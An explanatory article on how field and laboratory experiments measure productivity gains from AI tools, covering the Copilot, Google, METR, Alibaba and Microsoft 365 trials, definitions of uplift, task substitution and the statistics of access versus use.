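# Measuring how much AI assistance raises productivity with field experiments

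## What a productivity trial of AI tools estimates

Programmers, researchers and office staff now do much of their work with AI systems that write code, draft text or carry out whole tasks. A productivity trial is an experiment that measures how much more people produce with this help than they would without it. The result is usually called *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a person or group produces in a given time. An uplift of 1 means no change, and an uplift of 2 means twice as much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the UK AI Safety Institute instead links the word to the help AI might give people planning real-world harm, and that OpenAI links it to changes in performance between model versions. Some trials take place in a laboratory, where everyone does the same set task, and others in the field,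 where people do their ordinary work. Many trials involve programmers because they adopted the tools early and their work leaves a dated record.

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in three hours with an AI assistant. Whether the assistant helped depends on how long the same programmer would have taken to fix the same bug without it. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person or task without AI. The programmer can't measure it by fixing the bug again by hand, because they already know where the bug is.

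Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways round it. One is to assume that nothing relevant changes between two measurements. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on is comparing the room with itself a moment earlier, which is fine unless the lamp was already flickering. With people the assumption is much harder to defend, since a first attempt at a task usually changes the second. Holland's alternative is to give up on the single case and estimate an average, using a simple identity:

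average of (time with AI − time without AI) = average time with AI − average time without AI

Calculating the left side requires both numbers for every task, while the right side can be calculated from just two averages, which can come from different tasks or different people.

Comparing task times with and without AI measures the tool's effect only if the two sets of tasks are similar. Suppose a programmer has two short bugs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI, and two long bugs that each take 8 hours by hand and 6 with AI. Using AI for all four would cut the total from 20 hours to 14. But if the programmer uses AI only for the long bugs, the average time is 6 hours with AI and 2 hours without, so the tool appears to triple the time.

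In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which people or tasks get AI. The rest form the *control group*, which researchers use to estimate what would have happened without AI. People can't assign AI to the bugs they think suit it, so both groups tend to have similar proportions of long and short bugs. A large imbalance can easily occur by chance with four bugs, but seldom does with several hundred. A *confidence interval* measures how uncertain the estimate is because of this chance variation. It is the range of true effects compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

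Random assignment does not control who enters a study. A *selection effect* is bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. METR (2026), the research organisation behind several of these trials, reported in February 2026 that more and more developers were declining to join its latest trial because they did not want to work without AI. A trial can therefore compare its own participants fairly and still miss the people AI helps most.

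### Converting time into speed

Trials that time people usually report the *change in completion time*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define it as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus 1. Half the time is −50%, and twice the time is +100%. The *speed-up factor* is the time without AI divided by the time with AI for the same work. If S is the change in completion time, written as a decimal, then:

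speed-up factor = 1 / (1 + S)

| Change in completion time | A 10-hour job takes | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| +100% | 20 hours | 0.50 |
| +19% | 11.9 hours | 0.84 |
| 0% | 10 hours | 1.00 |
| −18% | 8.2 hours | 1.22 |
| −50% | 5 hours | 2.00 |
| −90% | 1 hour | 10.00 |

The +19% row is METR's result for early 2025, when experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without. Towards the bottom of the table, small differences in time saved become large differences in speed, because the speed factor has no upper limit as time saved approaches 100%. Saving 80% of the time gives a factor of 5, and saving 90% gives a factor of 10.

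In the February 2026 update, METR reported "a speedup of -18%" for one group of developers. This means their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speed-up factor of 1.22, though a reader could easily take the minus sign to mean a slowdown. Becker and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that this use of "speedup" is "a mild abuse of language", since the word refers to a rate and their figure is a change in time.

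Averaging speed-up factors across tasks can also be misleading. Suppose AI halves the time for one 1-hour task and doubles it for another. The speed-up factors are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests a gain. But the total time has risen from 2 hours to 2.5, so the overall factor is 0.8. Dividing the total time without AI by the total time with AI avoids this error.

### The GitHub Copilot experiment

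The best-known early figure, "55.8% faster", comes from a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested lines of code and whole functions as a programmer typed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork shortly before Copilot became generally available. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to a control group, which could still search the web. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

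Every participant wrote the same program, a toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic, and it counted as finished when it passed twelve automated tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, which is 55.8% less time, or a speed-up factor of 2.26. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 to 9. So the experiment gave good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but only a rough estimate of how much.

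Peng and colleagues also described the result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the gain, because people who finish a task in 44.2% of the time produce 126% more per hour.

They used a set task because it allows precise measurement. They warned that results might differ for work on large shared projects, and that they had not examined the effect on code quality. Becker and colleagues later objected that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the AI was trained on, which biases the comparison in the AI's favour.

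The trial's task left out much of a programmer's job. Participants didn't have to find their way around a large existing program, work out what the customer wanted, get the code past a reviewer or maintain it the following year. Writing new code faster doesn't reduce the time spent on those tasks. If a developer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on work like the toy server, and AI speeds up only those 10 hours by a factor of 2.26, the week's work shrinks to about 34 hours, a speedup of about 1.16 for the whole job.

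### Laboratory trials and field trials

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google adapted the Copilot task for a laboratory experiment closer to a Google engineer's ordinary work. In the summer of 2024, 96 full-time engineers received ten files of unfamiliar code, 474 lines in all, and had to add a service for logging messages and update the build and test files. The engineers with three AI features switched on averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the rest. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by about 21%, a speed-up factor of 1.27. The confidence interval ran from roughly 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted estimate does not rule out no effect.

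Paradis and colleagues suspect that their estimate differs from the Copilot figure mainly because they studied Google staff, while the Copilot trial studied a varied group of freelancers. They may be right, but the trials also differed in task, tools and year, and two trials are not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that Copilot raised the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 26%. If a pull request stands for a fixed amount of work, that is a factor of 1.26, almost the same as Google's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the Cui result as roughly half the laboratory figure for Copilot, but this compares 26% more output with 55.8% less time. In extra output per hour, the gains were 26% in the field and 126% in the laboratory, so the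 field gain was about a fifth as large.

A wider set of studies gives similar results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. It expressed each result as an effect size, g, which is the difference between the averages with and without AI divided by the spread of individual results. The effect was large in laboratories (g = 0.73), small in companies (0.19) and close to zero in open-source projects (0.01), where volunteers and firms develop software in public. Neither field figure differed significantly from zero, but this is limited evidence that AI has no effect there, because only three of the studies came from companies and four from open source, and five of the 14 counted code output instead of timing tasks. Still, it would be rash to assume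 that a laboratory gain will hold in ordinary work.

Laboratory and field estimates can differ without the laboratory one being wrong. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, pointed out that laboratory "control" can itself be a distortion if it is artificial to the people or the task. For example, a cash bonus for speed might well change how someone programs. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, traces the differences between designs to three features: who ends up in the study, what environment the researcher creates, and whether people know they are being studied. List concludes that designs which differ on these points estimate different quantities, and that readers should stop treating them as competing measurements of one thing. On this view, the Copilot experiment estimated how much faster freelancers write a toy server when they are paid for speed, and no later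 field trial could refute that estimate.

Another weakness of field trials is that many of them count lines of code, code changes or completed tasks. Becker and colleagues note that AI can raise all of these without anyone getting more done, since the code may be wordier or people may split one job into several tasks. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task.

### Choices that shape the estimate

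If an AI tool helps some people more than others, a trial's average estimate depends on whom its designers include. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot. In the Google trial, senior engineers, if anyone, seemed to gain more, though the difference was well within the range of chance.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. The Copilot and Google trials randomised people. METR's early-2025 trial randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. Companies can randomise whole teams, which is useful when colleagues affect one another's work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering these spillovers when choosing the unit, and checking whether people in the control group use AI anyway. If they do, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect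 usually shrinks.

The estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. People who have AI take on different work, so METR (2026), in a note from May, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. The choice of measure matters just as much. Minutes, pull requests and passed tests are all stand-ins for productivity, and AI can change some of them more than others.

Researchers must also decide what "without AI" means because, as Holland stressed, an effect is always relative to some alternative. The Copilot control group had web search, and METR let its developers use search engines even on tasks where it barred AI, although some search engines run on AI. A trial that compared a new AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) with last year's autocomplete would estimate a different effect from one that compared it with an unaided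 programmer.

Forecasters of AI progress follow these estimates closely because AI companies employ large numbers of programmers and researchers. If AI makes those people more productive, the next models should arrive sooner, and better models could raise productivity again. METR (2026), in its progress report for February 2026, presents its work on developer productivity as a way of understanding this acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the date of a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody can measure that point in advance, but a trial can try to measure today's uplift, which a forecast can use as a starting point. A forecaster who misreads 55.8% less time as 55.8% more output would start from a productivity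 multiplier of 1.56 instead of 2.26.

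## Three definitions of uplift and why they give different numbers

People who get AI tools often change what they work on. A programmer who can have a data dashboard in ten minutes will make more dashboards and spend less time on something else. The speed-up factor for the tasks this programmer did before AI can therefore be very different from the factor for the tasks they do now, and usually neither matches the increase in the value of their work.

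Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, worked out how the three figures are related. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among several tasks. Each task takes t hours to do once, and the worker does it x times. The total value of the work is u(x), which could be profit, the number of papers produced or anything else the worker wants to maximise. The worker chooses the mix of tasks that produces the most value in the time available. AI then reduces t for some tasks and the worker chooses again, usually moving time towards the tasks that now take less time. This shift is called *task substitution*.

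If 0 marks the time costs and tasks from before AI, 1 marks those from after it, and Σ means adding up over all tasks, then:

old-task uplift = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

new-task uplift = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

value uplift = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

*Old-task uplift* is how many times faster the worker could do their pre-AI tasks with AI. *New-task uplift* is how many times longer their current tasks would take without AI. "New tasks" are everything the worker does once AI is available, including work they do without it. *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable their work has become.

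The formula for value uplift only makes sense if value comes in meaningful units, such as dollars of profit. Otherwise, Cunningham and Whitfill measure value uplift in time, by comparing how long the worker would need to reach a given level of value with and without AI.

### Two worked examples

METR's May note setting out the three measures gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Each document takes an hour to write, and so does each pull request. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so a day with only one kind of output is worth nothing. The engineer does best by writing four of each, which gives a value of 4.

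AI then halves the time for a pull request and leaves the time for a document unchanged. The best choice is now four documents and eight pull requests. The engineer still spends half the day on each activity, and the value rises to √32, or about 5.66.

- **Old tasks:** Four documents and four pull requests took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it. The uplift is 8/6, or 33%.
- **New tasks:** Four documents and eight pull requests take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it. The uplift is 12/8, or 50%.
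- **Value:** The uplift is 5.66/4, or 41%.

All three figures are for the same engineer using the same tool. A trial that timed the old tasks would show a 25% reduction in completion time, and one that timed the new tasks would show a 33% reduction.

The figures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's more extreme example, AI cuts the time per pull request from five hours to one. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and completes an average of 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, they do four of each. The original day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, while the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without it.

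| Time for one pull request | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to ½ hour | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

So a researcher could truthfully report that AI made this engineer either 1.67 or 3 times as productive, depending only on which tasks the researcher timed.

### Why value uplift lies in the middle

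In both examples, value uplift is at least as large as old-task uplift and no larger than new-task uplift. This follows from the assumption that the engineer always picks the best available mix of tasks.

In the first example, the engineer with AI could keep the old mix and do a third more of everything, which would raise the value of the day by a third. They would only choose a different mix if it was at least as good, so value uplift can't be below 33%.

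We can find the upper limit by imagining that the engineer had tried the new mix before AI. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so in an 8-hour day the engineer could have done two-thirds of them, for two-thirds of the new value. The engineer chose four documents and four pull requests instead, which must have been at least as valuable. The old value was therefore at least two-thirds of the new value, so value uplift can't be above 50%.

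Economists had already solved this problem for the cost of living. Suppose beef gets more expensive but chicken doesn't. The extra cost of last year's shopping basket overstates the harm to shoppers, because they can switch to chicken, while the extra cost of this year's basket understates it, because they have already cut down on beef. METR traces these bounds to the economist A. A. Konüs, who showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between two such figures. Cunningham and Whitfill use the same result with hours in place of prices.

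### When the ordering fails

The proof requires value to be proportional to work, so that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value. Real work often has diminishing returns. If the engineer had to do four times as much of everything to double the value, the 41% gain in the first example would shrink to 19%, which is below the old-task uplift of 33%. Measuring value uplift in time avoids this problem because the engineer would still need 41% more time without AI to produce as much value as they do with it.

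The worker must also know how much AI helps with each task. This is a strong assumption, since the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Suppose that AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. They cut back to two documents, which take one hour, and spend the other seven hours on seven pull requests. Old-task uplift is still 33%, but new-task uplift is only 12.5%, because the new tasks would have taken nine hours without AI. The value of the day's work falls by 6%, from 4 to √14 (about 3.74), even though AI has made no task slower.

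METR lists other reasons why the ordering could reverse. People may spend time on tasks that AI does badly today because they want to learn how to use it or expect it to improve. It is also hard to give workers an incentive to maximise their productivity, and there is no standard way to divide a job into tasks.

Workers and employers also don't always value the same things. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which the time people saved with AI had almost no correlation (0.008) with changes in their output. Most of the saved time went to leisure at work and to other tasks. Workers can value leisure, so they may have gained a good deal while their employers gained little.

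### Cadillac tasks

Some tasks are worth doing only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from an earlier draft, Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars stay at their old prices. Someone who then buys a Cadillac instead of a Toyota gets a nicer car but doesn't gain the full difference between the old prices, because they were never willing to pay it.

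Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week. A dashboard takes 10 hours to build by hand and 1 hour with AI, and it is worth as much as 2 hours of the programmer's other work. The programmer builds no dashboards without AI and four with it, which is as many as they can use. AI doesn't help with anything else.

Old-task uplift is zero, because the programmer's old tasks take as long as before. The new tasks, four dashboards and 36 hours of other work, would have taken 76 hours without AI, so new-task uplift is 90%. The dashboards are worth only as much as 8 hours of the other work, which makes the whole week worth 44 hours of that work instead of 40, so value uplift is 10%.

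Cunningham and Whitfill explain the gap with a demand curve, which plots how many times someone would do a task against the time it takes. The gain in value is the area under this curve between the new time and the old time. In this example, the programmer wants four dashboards if each takes less than 2 hours and none if each takes longer, so the area is four dashboards times one hour, or 4 hours. New-task uplift instead counts the full 9 hours saved on each dashboard, or 36 hours in total. The overstatement has no upper limit, since a dashboard that took 1,000 hours by hand would still be worth only 2 hours to the programmer.

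Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them starting to build personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An app that would once have taken him months now took minutes. They argue that the gain in value was nevertheless modest, since he had built almost no apps before and so can't have valued them much relative to the time they required. This alone is weak evidence, because an app that wasn't worth months of work to him could still have been worth several weeks. The better evidence is that earlier AI tools had already reduced the time required and he still hadn't started. If the apps had been worth weeks of effort to him, he would probably have started then.

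Cunningham suggests that researchers could gather this kind of evidence deliberately by adding a delay to each task, such as several minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which tasks people drop. Someone who gives up on a dashboard because of a five-minute delay did not value it at ten hours of their time.

There is some evidence that Cadillac tasks are common among heavy users of AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. This included dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work. Some of it may be very useful, but the time saved on these tasks is a poor guide to their value.

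METR (2026) had the same problem when it analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff spent gave factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper limits on uplift, partly because of Cadillac tasks. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated no-AI time, would not have been done without AI.

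The factors also cover only the hours people spent with Claude Code, so they probably overstate the gain for a whole working day. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) also reported larger gains in speed (a median of 3x) than in value (a median of 1.4x to 2x).

A randomised trial does not remove this problem, because someone chooses the tasks before they are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR thinks developers in its early-2025 trial mostly did their usual kinds of work, in which case the three measures would have been similar. By the follow-up trial, some developers told METR that they attempted different types of task when they had AI agents. The time difference measured in that trial could therefore be accurate but still be a poor estimate of the difference in value.

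### Hulten's theorem and the 17% estimate

Task substitution also complicates estimates for the whole economy. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory made one in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task had taken with AI and how long it would take a professional without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced this by about 80%, a speed-up factor of 5.

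Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Their result was that current AI could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year for ten years, if its use spread to the whole economy over that time. METR restates this as a total gain of roughly 17%. In its version, Claude is in regular use for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and the calculation is:

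0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

This method relies on *Hulten's theorem*, which implies that if people spend 10% of their time on a task and become 1% more productive at it, total output rises by about 0.1%. The calculation leaves out how people will rearrange their time, because the effect is negligible when improvements are small.

Cunningham and Whitfill show that applying the formula to a gain as large as a fivefold speed-up, using the logarithm of the gain, amounts to assuming that people do 1% more of a task when the time it takes falls by 1%. Their share of time on the task then stays the same. The engineer with the documents and pull requests behaves this way, spending half the day on each before and after AI. For this engineer, the formula gives 0.5 × ln(2) = 0.35, which converts to a factor of 1.41, the correct value uplift.

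If people behave differently, the answer can change a lot. Cunningham calculated the gain in output from a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10% of working time. It depends on how easily extra work on those tasks can replace other work, and on whether the 10% describes people's time before or after they had AI:

| How well the tasks replace other work | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
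|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Time shares stay constant (elasticity 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The *elasticity* measures how readily people substitute one task for another. When it is 2, people move time towards the tasks that AI speeds up. If those tasks already took 10% of the day before AI, output rises by 40%. If they take 10% only now that AI has sped them up, they took about 2% before, and output rises by 8.7%. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly helps with tasks that substitute for other work. If so, a researcher who applies the simple formula to people's current use of time will overestimate the gain.

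Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, tested how much this assumption affects Anthropic's estimate. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks in an occupation, the gain of 1.8 percentage points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. With the original elasticity of 1, discounting the time savings for tasks at which Claude failed reduced the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations in Anthropic's chat app and 1.0 for use through its programming interface.

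METR objects that both estimates treat everything under one O*NET heading as equally affected by AI. Tamkin and McCrory took their task shares from the pre-AI economy. This would normally make an estimate too low, because it leaves out some of the gain from rearranging work. METR still thinks 17% is probably too high, because people can also substitute between tasks *within* a heading.

One O*NET heading covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". An office worker might spend ten hours a week on such documents, with one hour going to simple memos that Claude can draft five times as fast and nine hours to documents it can't help with. With Claude, the same documents would take 9.2 hours, an uplift of 9%. The worker might then write many more simple memos and fewer of the other documents, still spending ten hours a week in total. Claude's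 logs would contain only the memos, with their fivefold speed-up, and the time spent under the O*NET heading would be unchanged. Someone using Tamkin and McCrory's method would conclude that the worker had become five times as productive at preparing documents.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they assume their time estimates are reliable averages for all instances of a task, and that people probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to help most. Appel and colleagues' different elasticities don't fix this, because they apply only between O*NET tasks. METR points out that with enough substitution within each task, even an enormous speed-up in the logs is compatible with a tiny gain in value.

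## Trials that give some employees access to an AI tool

A firm can test an AI tool by giving it to some of its employees and counting what everyone produces over the following weeks or months. The firm takes the counts from records it already keeps, so the trial can cover thousands of people, whereas the laboratory experiments with Copilot and at Google had fewer than a hundred each.

In the simplest version, the firm records every employee's output for a few months before anyone has the tool. It then gives licences to a randomly chosen half, while the other half, the control group, carries on as before. At the end, researchers calculate how much each group's average output has changed since the early months, and subtract the control group's change from the other group's. Comparing changes removes lasting differences between people, such as a manager who writes little code. The subtraction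 also removes the effect of a holiday or a busy month, since these affect both groups alike.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

Employees can ignore a tool they are offered. The *effect of access* is the difference in productivity between employees offered the tool and those not offered it, whether or not they use it. The *effect of use* is how much the tool changes the productivity of those who use it because the firm offered it.

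Suppose a firm has 200 programmers who each complete one code change a month on average. It offers an AI tool to 100 of them, and 50 start using it. Nobody in the control group does. The control group completes 100 changes in a month and the other group completes 113, so access raised output by 13%. If the tool did nothing for the 50 people who ignored it, the 13 extra changes all came from the 50 who used it. That is 0.26 extra changes each, or 26% of an average programmer's output. In general:

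effect of use = effect of access / (share using the tool with access − share using it without access)

Here, 13% divided by 0.5 is 26%.

People who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an AI assistant for customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Staff who had lower customer ratings and slower chats before the trial used the assistant more, so comparing them with colleagues who didn't use it could have made a helpful tool look harmful. The formula avoids this problem because it starts from the difference between two groups that the firm chose at random.

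The formula is valid only if access affects output solely through use of the tool. This condition would fail if, for example, the firm gave employees with access a training session that also taught them something useful about their work. If the session alone raised the output of everyone in that group by 3%, the whole gain would be attributed to the half who used the tool, and the estimated effect of use would be 6 percentage points too high.

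Ni and colleagues tested the assumption. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 staff, all with less than a year's service. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which staff could send, edit or ignore. On an average day they used a suggestion in about 29% of their chats. Access reduced the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and total chat time by 1.1%. The estimated effects of using the assistant in every chat, compared with none, were about four times as large, at 27.6% and 4.1%.

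About 18% of the staff with access never used a suggestion, and Ni and colleagues found no significant effect of access on them. This supports the assumption that access has an effect only through use, but the test covers only people who ignored the assistant. When someone read a suggestion and then typed their own reply, the researchers recorded no use in that chat. If reading suggestions helped, the estimated effect of use is too high.

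Low take-up also makes the estimated effect of use less certain, because dividing by the take-up rate enlarges the error along with the estimate. If a trial measures the effect of access to within 10 percentage points, it measures the effect of use to within 20 points when half the staff use the tool, and to within 100 points when a tenth do. Each time take-up halves, the firm needs about four times as many employees in the trial for the same precision.

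A manager deciding whether to buy licences may care most about the effect of access, since some licences will go unused. Someone who wants to know what the tool does for the people who work with it needs the effect of use, but that estimate applies only to people who used the tool because they were offered it. People who would never use it might gain more or less if they did.

### GitHub Copilot at three firms

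The 26% rise in pull requests cited in the comparison of laboratory and field trials is the effect of using Copilot. The estimate comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Management Science*. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft. The firms ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot and shared the data afterwards, so the researchers had not registered an analysis plan in advance.

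Copilot was still an autocomplete tool, as in the laboratory experiment, and unlike today's agents, it could not take on a whole task. Developers accepted about a quarter of its suggestions.

Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, and invited about half of them to sign up. It assigned 616 developers individually and the other 1,130 in teams. In the first two weeks, 8.5% of those invited signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April 2023, and gave everyone access.

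Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, ran its trial with 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023. It offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot, and take-up levelled off at just over 60%. The third firm, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, invited all 3,054 of its participating developers to use Copilot over about six weeks in the autumn of 2023. It invited teams in random order, and those still waiting served as the control group.

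After removing people who had changed jobs, lacked data or started using Copilot too early, Cui and colleagues had 4,867 developers. They estimated the effect of use on each developer's weekly number of pull requests:

| Firm | Developers analysed | Extra pull requests | 95% confidence interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
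| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The combined estimate is 26.08%, with a *standard error* of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only about 6% of the weight, because its teams differed in access for a few weeks at most. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, since nearly two-thirds of the weight comes from the 1,521 at Microsoft.

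The three estimates differ widely, but by no more than chance would usually produce. Copilot's true effect may still differ between the firms. Cui and colleagues point out that Accenture's developers change their clients' live software, so each pull request goes through several stages of review, and that they may use less common programming languages, with which Copilot is less helpful. They also suspect that some developers there used Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers. Three firms are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

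The effect of access was much smaller. Before the control groups received Copilot, access raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7% at Microsoft and Accenture together, with a standard error of 3.6 points, and use raised them by an estimated 20%, with a standard error of 14 points. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. At Microsoft, the estimates were 3.9% for access and 22% for use, which implies that the share of developers using Copilot was only about 18 percentage points higher in the group with access, on average over those 29 weeks. Most of the developers who signed up did so only after the reminders.

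To get the more precise figure of 26%, Cui and colleagues included later weeks and gave the most weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. This is reasonable, because a week when both groups use Copilot equally reveals little about its effect. But without the weighting, the estimate is 19% with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and the confidence interval includes zero.

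Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial in 2023, after layoffs that removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined estimate to a 21% increase. The evidence as a whole suggests a gain, but it is about as consistent with a gain of 10% as with one of 40%.

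### Who gained most from Copilot

Microsoft also supplied data on how long its developers had worked there. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median, which was somewhere between two and four years. By the end of the study, 82% of the newer half had adopted Copilot, against 72% of the rest. Using Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% for the newer half and 13% for the rest. When developers were split by rank, the estimates were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones.

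Chance could explain these differences, even though they look large. The effect of access differed more clearly, with 15% more pull requests for newer developers and 5% fewer for the others. But that gap depends on both how many people used Copilot and how much it helped them. Cui and colleagues therefore have good evidence that newer staff gained more from being offered Copilot, but weaker evidence that they gained more from using it.

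### Customer support

The evidence that less experienced people gain more is stronger in customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large firm that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed their chats with customers and suggested replies. Workers with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

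The firm introduced the assistant in stages rather than assigning access at random, and the researchers compared workers who already had it with those who did not. This measures the effect only if both groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the firm had started with teams that were about to improve anyway, for example because they had just hired many beginners, the estimated effect would include that improvement.

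The Copilot data give some idea of how much random assignment can change the estimate. Cui and colleagues also simply compared developers who had taken up Copilot with those who had not. This comparison gave gains of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer, compared with randomised estimates of 27%, 18% and 54%. Much of the difference could be chance, but the simpler comparison was not consistently too high or too low, so no standard correction would fix it. Self-selection is probably less of a problem in the customer-support study, because the firm, rather than each worker, decided when the assistant arrived.

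The Alibaba trial, which did use random assignment, supports the finding about skill. Staff with low customer ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these staff handled several chats at once, since they spent longer away from each customer. Across all staff, ratings rose slightly and repeat contacts did not change.

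Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that people learned from the assistant. During outages, workers who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it. Giving people a tool for months has the advantage that the measured benefit can include this learning. If the same person alternates between working with and without AI, what they learn from it can also speed up their work without it, which makes the measured benefit too small.

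### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from GitHub Copilot, adds AI to office programs such as Outlook (email), Teams (meetings) and Word (documents). *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Each firm chose its participants, a random subset of whom received licences starting between September 2023 and April 2024. Microsoft's usage records showed how the participants spent their time for up to 24 weeks.

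Before the trial, these workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to the tool reduced this by 1.3 hours, and regular use reduced it by an estimated 3.6 hours. They replied to about as many email conversations as before. Their total time in meetings, total time in Word and number of completed documents did not change significantly.

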